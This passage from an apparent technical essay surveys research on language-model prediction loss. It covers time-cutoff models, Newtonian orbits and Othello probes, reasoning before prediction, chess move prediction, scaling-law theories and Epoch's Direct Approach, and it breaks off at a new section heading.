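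Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 and measured its loss on short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events from the *New York Times*. The loss per byte rose for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a similar rise in a model whose training text ends in 1913, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The loss of a modern Llama model on the same events stayed roughly flat.

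The rise comes partly from not knowing what happened and partly from not knowing how people would write about it. A description of a later event is also likely to contain later words, such as "television" or "software". *Chronologic* (2026) shows how much style can matter. Modern models sometimes did worse than chance at choosing between possible completions of historical passages, because they assigned a higher probability to modern wording than to the authentic answer.

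*Lüshi-1840* (2026) shows more directly that a rise in loss near a model's training cutoff is not enough to show that missing events caused it. The paper tested a classical Chinese model, trained on text up to 1840, on histories that narrate events year by year. The model's loss rose gradually, starting before the cutoff, partly because the court chronicles in its training text stop at 1820. Loss also rose for other models of old Chinese text, including one whose training collection contained the test work itself.

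Later information can also leak into the training text and make the rise too small. Levine and colleagues' model contains information about the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues traced their model's information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a long-running publication that the archive had filed under the year of its first volume.

Comparing models that differ only in their cutoff would reduce the problem of style. On text about an event of 1920, a model trained on text up to 1946 should have a lower loss than one trained on text up to 1913, and little of that difference would come from style, because the language changed little between 1913 and 1920. The difference would still measure how much it helps to have read about the event. Foresight would appear as an unexpectedly low loss in the earlier model. Levine and colleagues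 plan to test whether such forecasting improves with model size, but their first results do not settle this.

### Does prediction require a model of the world?

Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the general idea behind these examples, which is that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it, even though the text reveals them only in part. Shai and colleagues quote a stronger version from a 2023 podcast, in which Sutskever said that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

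Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this idea on planets, where the underlying reality is Newton's law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each next position in 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet. A model that already used Newton's law should have learned this easily.

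The model learned Newton's law of gravitation badly. Under that law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described the model's predicted forces and found a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. In one set, the predicted force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

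Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, a board game in which players place discs on 64 squares. Networks trained on lists of moves usually predicted legal next moves. But when they trained the networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong yet allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. The networks had apparently recovered just enough of the position to determine which moves were legal.

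In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with planets to the experiment's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn from data which positions were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make them more stable. A network given a long stretch of the orbit then learned to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. A network given only the last few positions learned to represent the force internally.

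Both solutions predict a simple orbit well, so accuracy on orbits cannot show which one a network has learned. Kepler's ellipses are correct in these simulations, which left out the planets' pull on each other. A network that continues ellipses fails only on tasks it was not trained on, such as identifying the force.

The orbit predictor may also have been further from its floor than its R² of 0.9999 suggests. That R² allows a typical error of 1 per cent of the spread in positions, which can amount to several of the 7,000 tokens. The simulated orbits involve no chance, so an ideal predictor that had seen enough of an orbit could name the right token almost every time. The experiment shows that a predictor can be very accurate without having learned the underlying law, but it doesn't show that this is possible for a predictor at the floor.

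Shai and colleagues' theory suggests a more precise version of Sutskever's claim. An ideal predictor must distinguish two histories if and only if they give different probabilities for the text that follows, however far ahead the difference appears. If a story reports the results of fair coin tosses, knowing whether the writer used a coin or a random-number generator doesn't improve prediction unless the story later mentions it. Two quite different mechanisms can produce exactly the same text, and even perfect prediction would not then show which one produced it.

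For Othello, this version requires knowing the whole board. Two boards with the same legal moves now will usually have different legal moves later, so a network that confuses them must eventually make worse predictions. For planets, it requires knowing whatever determines their future positions, which could be the ellipse or the masses and velocities. But human text also describes comets that pass close to Jupiter, spacecraft that fire their engines and students' attempts to calculate a force, and a predictor that only continues ellipses would lose bits on all of them.

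So the more varied the text, the less a predictor can rely on shortcuts and still reach the minimum possible loss. Actual models don't reach that minimum, though, and one reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that a fact about the training task is not yet a fact about the models. A shortcut adds to the loss only on passages where it fails, and if those passages are rare, a model can rely on it and still have an average loss very close to the minimum.

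## Does approaching the floor require reasoning?

Shortcuts are most likely to fail where the next words depend on something the writer worked out. A mathematician may spend a month on a proof before typing the conclusion, but a base model has to assign a probability to that conclusion with about as much computation as it uses for a comma. Yudkowsky points out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that people write much of the text on the internet over hours or days, while the training objective rewards a model for predicting it on the fly.

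The limit comes from the design of the transformer, which is a stack of layers that each work on the output of the layer below. A layer can also use what the network computed for earlier tokens, but only the results from lower layers. The longest chain of dependent steps is therefore no longer than the stack. A longer text allows more calculations in parallel without lengthening this chain. Yudkowsky's loose figure for GPT-4 is 200 steps.

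Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit, because each token the model writes becomes input to its first layer. *Thoughtbubbles* (2025) cites mathematical results showing that a standard transformer can solve only a limited range of problems in one pass, and that written reasoning extends that range.

*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem in which two consecutive perfect squares differ by 35 and the reader must find the greater one. Since (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, n must be 17, and the answer is 18², or 324. If a page contains only the question and the answer, a predictor has to work all of this out before it predicts the first digit. A predictor that can only narrow the answer to a square between 1 and 1,000 has 31 candidates and loses about 5 bits. If the algebra appears on the page first, a predictor can work towards 324 one token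 at a time.

A network can also do some of the work early. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that training makes a transformer's computation at each token useful for predicting later tokens as well as the next one. After "The Eiffel Tower", for example, a model starts retrieving the tower's location, even though the next word is probably "is". In the paper's informal experiments, transformers that could not learn to prepare in this way did worse, and the gap grew with model size. But a network can't prepare the answer to a question before the question appears in the text.

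### Where reasoning can help

Reasoning cannot lower the floor for a predictor with unlimited computing power. Call the text that a model writes for itself before predicting a thought. The model produces its thought C from the context X, perhaps with some random choices, so C contains no information about the next token Y that X lacks:

H(Y|X, C) = H(Y|X).

Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *Quiet-STaR* that thoughts offer no advantage in principle to a model that already has the right probabilities. Thoughts can only bring a limited predictor closer to those probabilities, by making information in the context usable.

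Reasoning should therefore help mainly with tokens that the context largely determines, but only through a calculation too long for one pass. These include answers to problems, the output of a program, the next step in a proof, a move in a game and sometimes the claim after "therefore". Reasoning helps little with the "ing" that follows "the person is run-", an example from Zelikman and colleagues, because a good model already gives it a probability close to 1. It also helps little with a new character's name, which can't be worked out from the context.

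How long a text took to write doesn't reliably indicate how hard it is to predict. A poet may spend all afternoon trying rhymes and rewrite the first line to suit the third. The predictor is given the finished first line, so it has to choose among only the few words that rhyme with it and make sense. The list of primes, by contrast, is quick to write but may be infeasible to predict.

A model's own uncertainty can also be a misleading guide to where extra computation will help. *Thoughtbubbles* gives extra computation to tokens the model is very unsure about, but a model may be unsure because a token is hard to work out or because the writer had a free choice. Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catch Your Breath* that a method that pauses whenever confidence is low cannot distinguish these cases.

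### Thinking before ordinary words

Zelikman and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to think while predicting ordinary text. They further trained Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on web pages rich in mathematics. After every token, the model generated several short thoughts and then predicted the next few tokens. A small added network set how much weight to give the prediction made after each thought. Training reinforced the thoughts that made the real continuation more likely than the average thought did.

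The thoughts made little difference on the average token. They helped mainly on difficult tokens, such as those where a proof cites a theorem by name or starts a new step. In a passage about making magnesium nitride, a thought that recalled the starting material helped the model predict that the procedure begins by heating the metal. After training on technical web pages, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 5.9 to 10.9 per cent without any training on such problems. When Zelikman and colleagues trained on general web pages instead, it rose only to 8.1 per cent, which fits their expectation that technical pages contain more tokens worth thinking about.

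Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, used much longer thoughts. They started with a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason about problems, and trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. They skipped the tokens that a smaller model found easy. Before each remaining token, the larger model wrote a thought and predicted what came next, earning a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

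On new problems from the same collection, the share of correct guesses rose from 41.6 to 45.1 per cent for tokens above a modest level of uncertainty, and from 20.4 to 23.8 per cent for the most uncertain ones. Before this training, the model's accuracy fell to about 3 per cent when it reasoned before guessing, so its skill at solving problems did not carry over directly to predicting text.

Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the collection, because the comparison model had no extra training on it. Accuracy also differs from log loss, because the all-or-nothing reward is highest for a model that always predicts the most likely token, such as "tea" after "a cup of". Some of the reasoning was not mathematical. In one sample, the model considers whether "examples", "steps" or "methods" usually follows "we can go over some".

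Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replaced this reward with one based on log loss:

reward = log P(next token | context, thought) − log P′(next token | context).

Here P′ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that does not think first. The average reward equals the reduction in log loss relative to that copy. This method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0 per cent, while ordinary training on the same text raised it to 30.9. In another comparison, ordinary training used 35 times as much text to match the method's computation, and scored 38.0 per cent to the method's 43.4. These scores are good evidence that rewarding useful thoughts improves reasoning, but they do not measure how far the loss on ordinary text fell.

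Later designs move from single tokens to longer passages. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model reason before predicting the whole next segment of a text. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues use a stronger model to insert thoughts into the training text, then apply reinforcement learning to make the thoughts more useful.

### What thinking does to log loss

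The clearest measurements of log loss come from Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, to give a reference answer either immediately or after writing a thought. The reward for a thought was the log probability that the model then assigned to the reference answer. The table shows the loss in nats per token.

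| Text to predict | Qwen, at once | Qwen, thinking first | Llama, at once | Llama, thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, MATH | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Short answers, DeepScaleR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Long proofs | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Long answers to general requests | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The figures for models that think before answering use the probability averaged over 32 thoughts. Averaging lowers the loss because log loss heavily penalises confidence in a wrong answer. Suppose half of a model's thoughts lead it to give the right answer a probability of 90 per cent, and the other half 10 per cent. The expected loss from a single thought is 1.74 bits, while averaging gives a probability of 50 per cent and a loss of 1 bit. For Qwen on MATH, the loss was 0.44 nats with a single thought and 0.39 with averaging.

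Thinking lowered the loss on short mathematical answers by a fifth to two fifths, but made no difference to long proofs or general answers. On the long texts, the models' thoughts shrank to fewer than 20 tokens during training, so they had practically stopped reasoning. Keeping the thoughts long did not lower the loss. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that a long answer may give a model enough room to reason internally as it goes along. They also cite an earlier experiment in which reasoning did help with long answers after about ten times as much training. The result is therefore weak evidence that proofs can be predicted equally well without reasoning.

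The same experiments show that better reasoning can come with worse prediction. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues rewarded Qwen only for correct MATH answers, it got 56 per cent right, compared with 18 per cent for the version that answered at once. Yet its loss was 2.11 nats per token, three times that of the other version. A reward for correctness barely penalises a model for being 99.9 per cent sure of a wrong answer rather than 90 per cent sure, but log loss penalises the extra confidence heavily.

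### Thoughts as hidden causes

Ruan and colleagues treat the writer's reasoning as a hidden cause of the text, like the writer's identity, so the ideal prediction is a weighted average over possible thoughts instead of possible authors. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write out the background knowledge and reasoning missing from mathematical web pages, then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the pages and thoughts together. It solved 25.4 per cent of MATH problems, compared with 5.7 per cent after repeated training on the pages alone. Some of this gain came from the stronger model's help. But training on pages that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to include the reasoning gave a score of only 19.4 per cent, so keeping the thoughts separate from the text also helped.

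GPT-4o-mini could see each passage when it wrote the thought behind it, so the thought could contain information about the coming words. H(Y|X, C) can then be far below H(Y|X). Such thoughts are useful for training, but a low loss with their help would not show that anyone could have predicted the passage. In a second experiment, the small model wrote four thoughts of its own for each passage and kept one, favouring thoughts that were plausible in advance and made the passage likely. Ruan and colleagues counted the information in the thoughts toward the loss on new pages, and the loss still fell over successive rounds.

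### More computation without words

A model can also use extra computation without writing anything. Galashov and colleagues gave a model pause tokens, which are blank inputs that let the network process the context again before answering. The model could output a "don't know" signal up to three times per token to get more pauses. On general web pages, this lowered the loss of Gemma3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter Google model, from 2.37 to 2.32 nats per token. The reduction is about 2 per cent, or roughly 0.02 bits per character.

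This is the most direct evidence here on ordinary text, and it suggests that more computation gives a small but real benefit. It does not show that the benefit comes from reasoning. The pauses run in parallel, so they add computation without lengthening the chain of dependent steps, and a slightly larger model might have improved in the same way.

Other designs do lengthen the chain. *AdaPonderLM* (2026) varies how many times a model repeats its calculation for each token, and uses about 10 per cent less computation than a version with a fixed number of repeats, at similar test scores. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) has the network generate several hidden tokens, trained to match the coming words, before it produces the next visible one. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) instead gradually removes the written thoughts during training, with the aim that the model will predict directly what it used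 to need those thoughts to work out.

### Predicting a chess move

Chess is a good case for separating these demands because engines can find strong moves that people miss, and people leave records of their games. A strong player chooses a move by considering the replies to it, so considering them also helps a predictor, as *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out.

Suppose a position offers a tempting capture and a quiet retreat. One wins and the other loses, but only a calculation several moves deep shows which. The capture wins in half of these positions. Experts play the winning move 90 per cent of the time, the losing move 5 per cent and something else 5 per cent. Beginners do not calculate, so they capture 70 per cent of the time, retreat 10 per cent and do something else 20 per cent, whichever move wins. The table gives the average loss in bits, counting "something else" as one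 outcome.

| Players | Lowest possible loss | Predictor that cannot calculate | Predictor that expects expert play from everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.57 | 1.24 | 0.57 |
| Beginners | 1.16 | 1.16 | 2.65 |

Calculating reduces prediction loss by 0.67 bits on each expert move but doesn't help with beginners' moves. A predictor that always finds the winning move and predicts that every player will play it does much worse on beginners than one that cannot calculate at all. The ideal predictor needs to calculate and also to estimate the player's strength from a stated rating or earlier moves.

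Real players show a similar pattern. In 2020, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues released Maia, a set of nine neural networks trained on games from the website Lichess, each on a different rating band between 1100 and 1900. The networks predicted the exact move a person played about half the time, and each did best on players rated near the level it was trained on. Engines built to win matched human moves less often. Maia does not search through sequences of moves and replies. Adding ordinary search made its predictions worse, because search favours the best move over the likely one. Its 2024 successor, Maia-2, uses a single network for the whole range of ratings.

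A restrained kind of search helps predict the moves of strong players. In 2022, Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues combined a network that imitates people with a search that is penalized for straying far from the network's predictions. In chess and Go, the combination predicted these players' moves better than imitation alone.

But a predictor may not have to search when it predicts. In 2024, Google DeepMind trained a transformer on a chess engine's assessments of positions, and the transformer played online blitz at grandmaster level without searching. It had learned to compute, in a fixed number of steps, much of what the engine found by search. This worked for typical positions, but the transformer could still fail on one that needs an unusually long calculation.

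A match rate of one half doesn't measure how predictable human play is, because some of the misses come from calculations that the network failed to make. Only the misses that come from a player's taste or from mistakes that nobody could foresee count toward the floor.

### Predicting mistakes

An ideal predictor has to give mistakes their true probability, in arithmetic as much as in chess. Suppose that 80 per cent of pupils correctly answer 14 to the homework problem 52 − 38, 10 per cent write 26 because they take the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and the rest write something else. A predictor that can do arithmetic but doesn't model pupils' mistakes might give 14 a probability of 80 per cent and spread the rest evenly over the other 99 whole numbers below 100. Its loss when a pupil writes 26 is then 9.0 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for the ideal predictor.

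If this pupil has made the same mistake in earlier sums, the ideal predictor assigns most of its probability for 71 − 46 to 35 instead of 25. To arrive at 35, it has to carry out the faulty method correctly. It also needs the correct method to predict the answers of pupils who use it, and this pupil may later become one of them.

Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who knows you well enough to guess which errors you will make. She can reproduce them on stage without being as error-prone as you. The argument is sound for an ideal predictor, but it doesn't show that a real model knows the right answer whenever it predicts a wrong one. A model could learn the faulty subtraction as a separate pattern. And if nearly everyone who writes about a subject repeats the same false belief, knowing the truth lowers the loss only on the few texts that correct it.

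### How much text needs reasoning?

Zelikman and colleagues conjecture that additional thought has little or no effect on prediction for most passages of online text. If they are right, a model could come close to the floor on ordinary text without much reasoning. A predictor that cannot solve the problem about consecutive squares incurs about 5 bits of extra loss on the answer. On a 3,000-character page with one such answer, that is less than 0.002 bits per character, a tenth of what Galashov and colleagues gained from pauses.

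One reader of Yudkowsky's essay defended it by arguing that the training objective keeps rewarding better inference beyond human level, because there is always some text that a more capable predictor would predict better. By the defender's account, another reader objected that we can infer little from the lowest possible loss about what a particular system with limited computing power will achieve. Both claims can be true, because the reward for reasoning never disappears but is so small on ordinary text that training may improve many other things first.

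How much reasoning matters depends on the text. In a collection of bare mathematical answers, nearly every token depends on a calculation, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that thinking first lowered their models' loss on it by 0.2 to 0.3 nats per token. A model that cannot reason, in words or within its layers, would stay well above the floor on that collection even if it predicted news reports and recipes almost perfectly.

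## How much ability could the last hundredth of a bit hold?

Suppose a model learns a kind of reasoning that saves 5 bits on one token in 10,000 and changes nothing else. Its average loss falls by 0.0005 bits per token. If its loss was 2 nats (2.9 bits) per token, that is a drop of about 0.02 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the average would probably miss it, even though the model can now solve problems it used to get wrong.

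At four characters per token, a hundredth of a bit per character is 0.04 bits per token. That equals the combined savings from 80 abilities of this size, or from 8,000 if each one helps with only one token in a million. But obscure facts could account for the same amount. Over a 3,000-character page it adds up to 30 bits, and a model could save nearly all of them by knowing three names that it would otherwise give a probability of one in a thousand each.

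Such small differences are also hard to measure. If per-token loss has a standard deviation of 3 bits, an average over 10 million tokens has a standard error of about 0.001 bits, twice the gain in the example. Comparing two models on the same text removes much of this noise, but the average still doesn't show which tokens made the difference. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that this averaging is part of what makes test scores hard to predict from loss, and proposes a neural network that predicts the scores from the losses on individual tokens.

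### Are the last bits the deepest?

In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen argued that the last small gains in prediction are the hardest and the most revealing. A model in training first learns how common each letter is, which cuts its loss from 8 bits per character to about 5. Learning to spell brings the loss to 3 or 4 bits, and learning which words go together brings it below 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. Each further gain is smaller and takes longer, because the remaining errors are rare and depend on words far back in the text.

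If a sentence says that Janelle ate ice cream because she likes sweet things, a model that gives "he" and "she" equal probability loses 1 bit on the pronoun, which is less than 0.02 bits per character averaged over that sentence. Describing someone as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the loss. So a model that has learned all the easy patterns can improve only by getting better at things like logic, cause and effect, and people's motives. Branwen compares this with human decisions. Most people handle everyday actions about equally well, but one bad choice among millions can put someone in prison, so a small average improvement matters a great deal if it affects such choices.

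These examples show that important abilities can be worth very few bits, but not that most of the remaining bits come from important abilities. Branwen raises this doubt too, suggesting that a model might keep absorbing facts and surface details without ever learning to reason, or that there might not be enough text to teach it to reason.

A sceptic could add that the gap consists mostly of trivia such as names, numbers and formatting. Web pages are full of details like a town councillor's name, a part number in a catalogue or a website's date format, which someone who has seen them before can predict without thinking.

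Branwen put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character. He asked how anyone could say that a model didn't understand if it reached that level and predicted text as well as a person in every situation. The figure is no longer a useful test, because the people in the experiments described earlier did much worse than it, and several base models now do better than it on ordinary web pages.

The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepts that perfect prediction would require a large share of all human abilities, but questions how soon those abilities would appear. They might all depend on a final reduction in loss too small to distinguish from sampling noise without a vastly larger test set. Training could then lower the loss for decades without making models noticeably more able. Branwen and nost therefore disagree about where in the remaining loss the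 abilities lie, and nobody can work that out from the meaning of perfect prediction.

### Sorting the loss by token

One way to find out is to look at the loss on individual tokens. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, using about 10 million tokens of varied text and Pythia models with up to 6.4 billion parameters. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but they contributed little to the average. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, which the model had given a probability between about one in 30 and one in 1,000.

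Some of this loss is entropy, so the tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits include free choices by the writer as well as facts the model never learned and inferences it failed to make.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues come closer to isolating the reducible part by measuring how much similar models disagree, since disagreement can't come from the entropy. They grouped tokens by how uncertain a fixed reference model was about them. As the Pythia models grew, disagreement shrank more slowly on the tokens the reference model found difficult, so those tokens made up a growing share of the total disagreement. Disagreement was also higher on chess games, music notation, chemical formulas and formal proofs than on ordinary web pages.

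This suggests that the loss larger models could still remove is increasingly concentrated on hard tokens. It doesn't show whether those tokens are hard because they require reasoning or an obscure fact. Chess and formal proofs have strict rules, so a predictor can gain a lot by calculating, but they were also unfamiliar text for these models. Disagreement also leaves out every error the models share, which could include the most difficult inferences.

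### From lower loss to more skills

Arora and Goyal's theory starts from the question of why a model trained on a trillion tokens can do much more than one trained on 100 billion, even though its total loss is only slightly lower. They argue that most of the loss is entropy, which stays the same, while making both the model and its training text ten times larger cuts the reducible loss roughly in half.

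The theory treats text as a collection of pieces, each between a paragraph and a few pages long. Understanding a piece takes k skills, drawn at random from a large set. At test time, an unknown process adds multiple-choice questions to the pieces, like the one about who feared violence. The theory depends on the assumption that a model's average loss on these questions is within a factor of about 1.1 of its reducible loss on ordinary text.

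Let θ be the fraction of pieces in which the model gets a question wrong. These mistakes could in principle all involve the same few skills. But every piece also draws on other skills at random, which limits how concentrated the mistakes can be. Arora and Goyal prove that at most a fraction α of the skills fail in more than βθ of their pieces, for any α and β that satisfy

H(θ) < kθ D(αβ‖α).

Here H(θ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability θ, and D is the divergence between two coins with the stated probabilities of heads. The left side reflects the number of ways to choose the pieces with mistakes. The right side reflects how unlikely random connections are to concentrate so many mistakes on so few skills. For example, if 5 per cent of pieces contain a mistake and each piece uses eight skills, at least 80 per cent of skills fail in no more than about 17 per cent of the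 pieces that need them.

The theory also applies to combinations of skills. If the reducible loss halves and we join the pieces of text in pairs, each joined piece is about as likely to contain a mistake as a single piece was before, and it uses k random pairs of skills. The theorem then gives pairs of skills the same guarantee that single skills had before. Another halving extends the guarantee to groups of four, and a third to groups of eight. With 10,000 skills there are about 10³² ways to choose eight in order, far more than the 10¹³ tokens in a large training collection, so the model must be able to combine skills that never appeared together in its training data.

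If this is right, improvement depends on the proportion by which the reducible loss falls. Cutting it from 0.02 to 0.01 bits per character brings the same kind of improvement as cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1. But calculating the proportion requires knowing the floor. On the recent web pages discussed earlier, a further drop of 0.012 bits per byte would remove half of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's reducible loss under the best estimate of the floor, but only a ninth under the lowest estimate.

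The assumption about test questions is the weakest part. If most of the reducible loss came from names and formatting, a model could lower it without understanding the text any better, and accuracy on questions about meaning would not track the loss. Arora and Goyal do prove that if the reducible loss at some position is ε nats, there is a two-option question that the model gets wrong with a probability of at most √(2ε). But this question only asks which of two lists contains the next word, and they describe such questions as fairly artificial. The bound is also loose, since a reducible loss of 0.01 nats still allows an error rate of 14 per cent. The theory covers only text like the training text, and some skills can remain unlearned under it.

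### A long tail of patterns

Michaud and colleagues propose that models learn in separate units, which they call quanta. A quantum could be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill such as continuing a numbered list. They assume that a model has either learned a quantum or not, that it learns the most useful ones first, and that the share of predictions that use the kth quantum is proportional to k^−(1+α). If every quantum saves the same number of bits each time it applies, then a model that has learned the first n of them has a reducible loss proportional to

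Σ k^−(1+α), over all k > n,

which is roughly proportional to n^−α. If each quantum also takes up a fixed number of parameters, the reducible loss falls as a power of model size, just as in a scaling law.

They built a toy problem with this structure, made up of 500 tasks. Each task is to tell whether the number of 1s in three particular positions of a 100-digit string is odd or even, and some tasks come up much more often than others. Small networks learned each task abruptly, and generally learned the common ones first, while the average loss fell smoothly. A scaling curve can therefore be smooth even when the underlying gains in ability are sudden.

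The evidence for language is weaker. From the Pythia losses, Michaud and colleagues estimated an α of 0.083, so the quanta's shares should fall with an exponent of 1.083. To check this, they grouped 10,000 tokens by which of a small model's parameters mattered for predicting them. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2. On most tokens, the loss also improved gradually across several model sizes. That could mean that most predictions use many quanta. It could also mean that there are no separate units at all, and they acknowledge that this might be the simpler explanation.

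nost had the second impression after reading tens of thousands of samples from GPT models. Each larger model seemed slightly better at everything, and hardly any ability appeared suddenly. A later note in the same post adds that BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, had found some abrupt improvements at around 100 billion parameters.

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, develop the same idea into a general account of scaling laws. They rank patterns from most to least common and assume that a model learns them in that order. With more parameters, text or computing power, the model gets further down the list, and its reducible loss is the combined frequency of the patterns it hasn't learned. If text is the limit, a model can learn only the patterns that occur often enough in its training data. With α = 0.5, eight times as much text gives the model four times as many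 patterns and halves its reducible loss. The exponent is the same whether a pattern has to occur once or many times. The derivation requires the patterns to be independent, so that learning one doesn't help with another. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) also attributes scaling laws to increasingly rare features in natural data, not to network design.

These models imply that to halve its reducible loss, a language model needs 2^(1/α) times as many quanta as it already has. With α = 0.083, that is more than 4,000 times as many. But this α comes from a fit to the total loss with no floor, which makes the decline look slower than it is. With an exponent of 0.34, as in the Chinchilla fit, the number is about eight. Even then, each halving requires the model to learn about seven times as much as it has learned so far.

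So the last hundredth of a bit could hold far more separate items than all the loss before it, but each would be rarer than anything the model had already learned. Many would probably be facts, such as the birthplace of a minor politician, that help on very few pages. General skills such as arithmetic help with many subjects, so a model should learn them earlier. This favours the sceptic, but Arora and Goyal's theory favours Branwen, because it implies that a rare passage may need only a new combination of common skills. How much ability a model gains from predicting the rare parts of text depends on whether they mostly require new facts or new combinations of skills, and a smooth scaling curve is compatible with both.

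*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* explains the remaining loss by distance instead of rarity. Words far apart in a text are only weakly related, with a correlation that falls as n^−β for a distance of n tokens. In a sample of P tokens, random noise hides any correlation smaller than about 1/√P, so a model can learn to use context only up to a distance of about P^(1/2β). If the uncertainty above the entropy rate falls as n^−γ with n tokens of context, the reducible loss should fall as

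P^(−γ/2β).

Both exponents can be measured on the text, and the formula matched the learning curves of models trained on short stories and on Wikipedia articles. According to this account, the last bits are in connections between distant parts of a document. These seem closer to Branwen's example of a character who is alive and then dead than to a catalogue of part numbers. Barkeshli and colleagues also found power laws in experiments with random walks, where the data had no long tail. A power law in the loss is therefore weak evidence that models learn patterns in order from most common to rarest.

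### Telling a model from a person

Another way to interpret a small reducible loss is to ask how much text someone would need to tell the model from a person. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) develop this in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, and the research group Epoch AI calls it the Direct Approach. Imagine an ideal judge who knows both the true probabilities p and the model's probabilities q, and starts with even odds on who wrote a text. With each token, the judge multiplies the odds in favour of a human author by p/q. If a person did write the text, the logarithm of the odds grows by D(p‖q) per token on average. This is the reducible loss, so

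tokens needed ≈ ln(odds) ÷ reducible loss in nats per token.

The corrected Chinchilla fit gives the 70-billion-parameter model a reducible loss of 0.157 nats per token. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.61, so the judge needs about 4.61 / 0.157 = 29 tokens, or some 20 words, to reach odds of 100 to 1. Other fits to the same data give 20 to 40 tokens.

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that human judges draw conclusions more slowly than the ideal judge by a constant factor, perhaps because people notice only part of the evidence. They guess that this factor is probably between about 10 and 290. The table shows how many characters a judge would need to reach odds of 100 to 1, at four characters per token.

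| Reducible loss, bits per character | Ideal judge | 10 times slower | 290 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.057 (Chinchilla) | 117 | 1,170 | 34,000 |
| 0.01 | 660 | 6,600 | 190,000 |
| 0.001 | 6,600 | 66,000 | 1.9 million |

They then assume that a model can do a task at least as well as a person if a skilled judge can't tell their work apart over a long enough text. They averaged guesses by Epoch staff to estimate that the necessary length is roughly 3,000 to 140,000 tokens for a model that could transform the economy. For 10,000 tokens and a judge 50 times slower than an ideal one, the model needs a reducible loss of about 0.023 nats per token, or 0.008 bits per character. By this calculation, a model would have to come within a hundredth of a bit per character of the entropy of human text to pass for an expert over a long report.

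Barnett and Besiroglu stress that the method gives only an upper limit on what a capable model needs. A program can play Go brilliantly in a style that nobody would mistake for a person's. Similarly, small habits of spelling or layout could distinguish a model's text from a person's long after the model had learned to do the same work. If most of the reducible loss comes from such trivial details, the limit could be far too high.

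*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) identifies a key assumption that a model whose text is indistinguishable from a person's is also competent. This assumption is sound only if the text is long enough to test the ability in question. A model that lacks the reasoning from the first example has an extra loss of 0.0005 bits per token, so even an ideal judge would need about 13,000 tokens to notice. The model could pass for a person in much shorter texts without being able to reason that way.

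The formula also describes a judge who reads human text. If the model wrote the text, the evidence instead grows by D(q‖p) per token, which the loss on human text does not determine. In the example of predictor B and its cups of tea, the evidence grows by 0.75 bits per word for human text and 0.53 for B's own. A model writing a long text also has to continue from its own earlier mistakes, while its loss measures only how well it continues human text.

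Finally, the calculation assumes that the fitted constant E equals the entropy of text. If E also includes errors that models of this kind never stop making, a judge could use those errors to recognise a model however close its loss came to E. No one had measured how much slower human judges are than an ideal one, although Barnett and Besiroglu describe an experiment that would. Their forecast of the computing power needed spans dozens of orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI says that the outputs of its forecasting model are not its builders' considered views.

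### Small errors in long tasks

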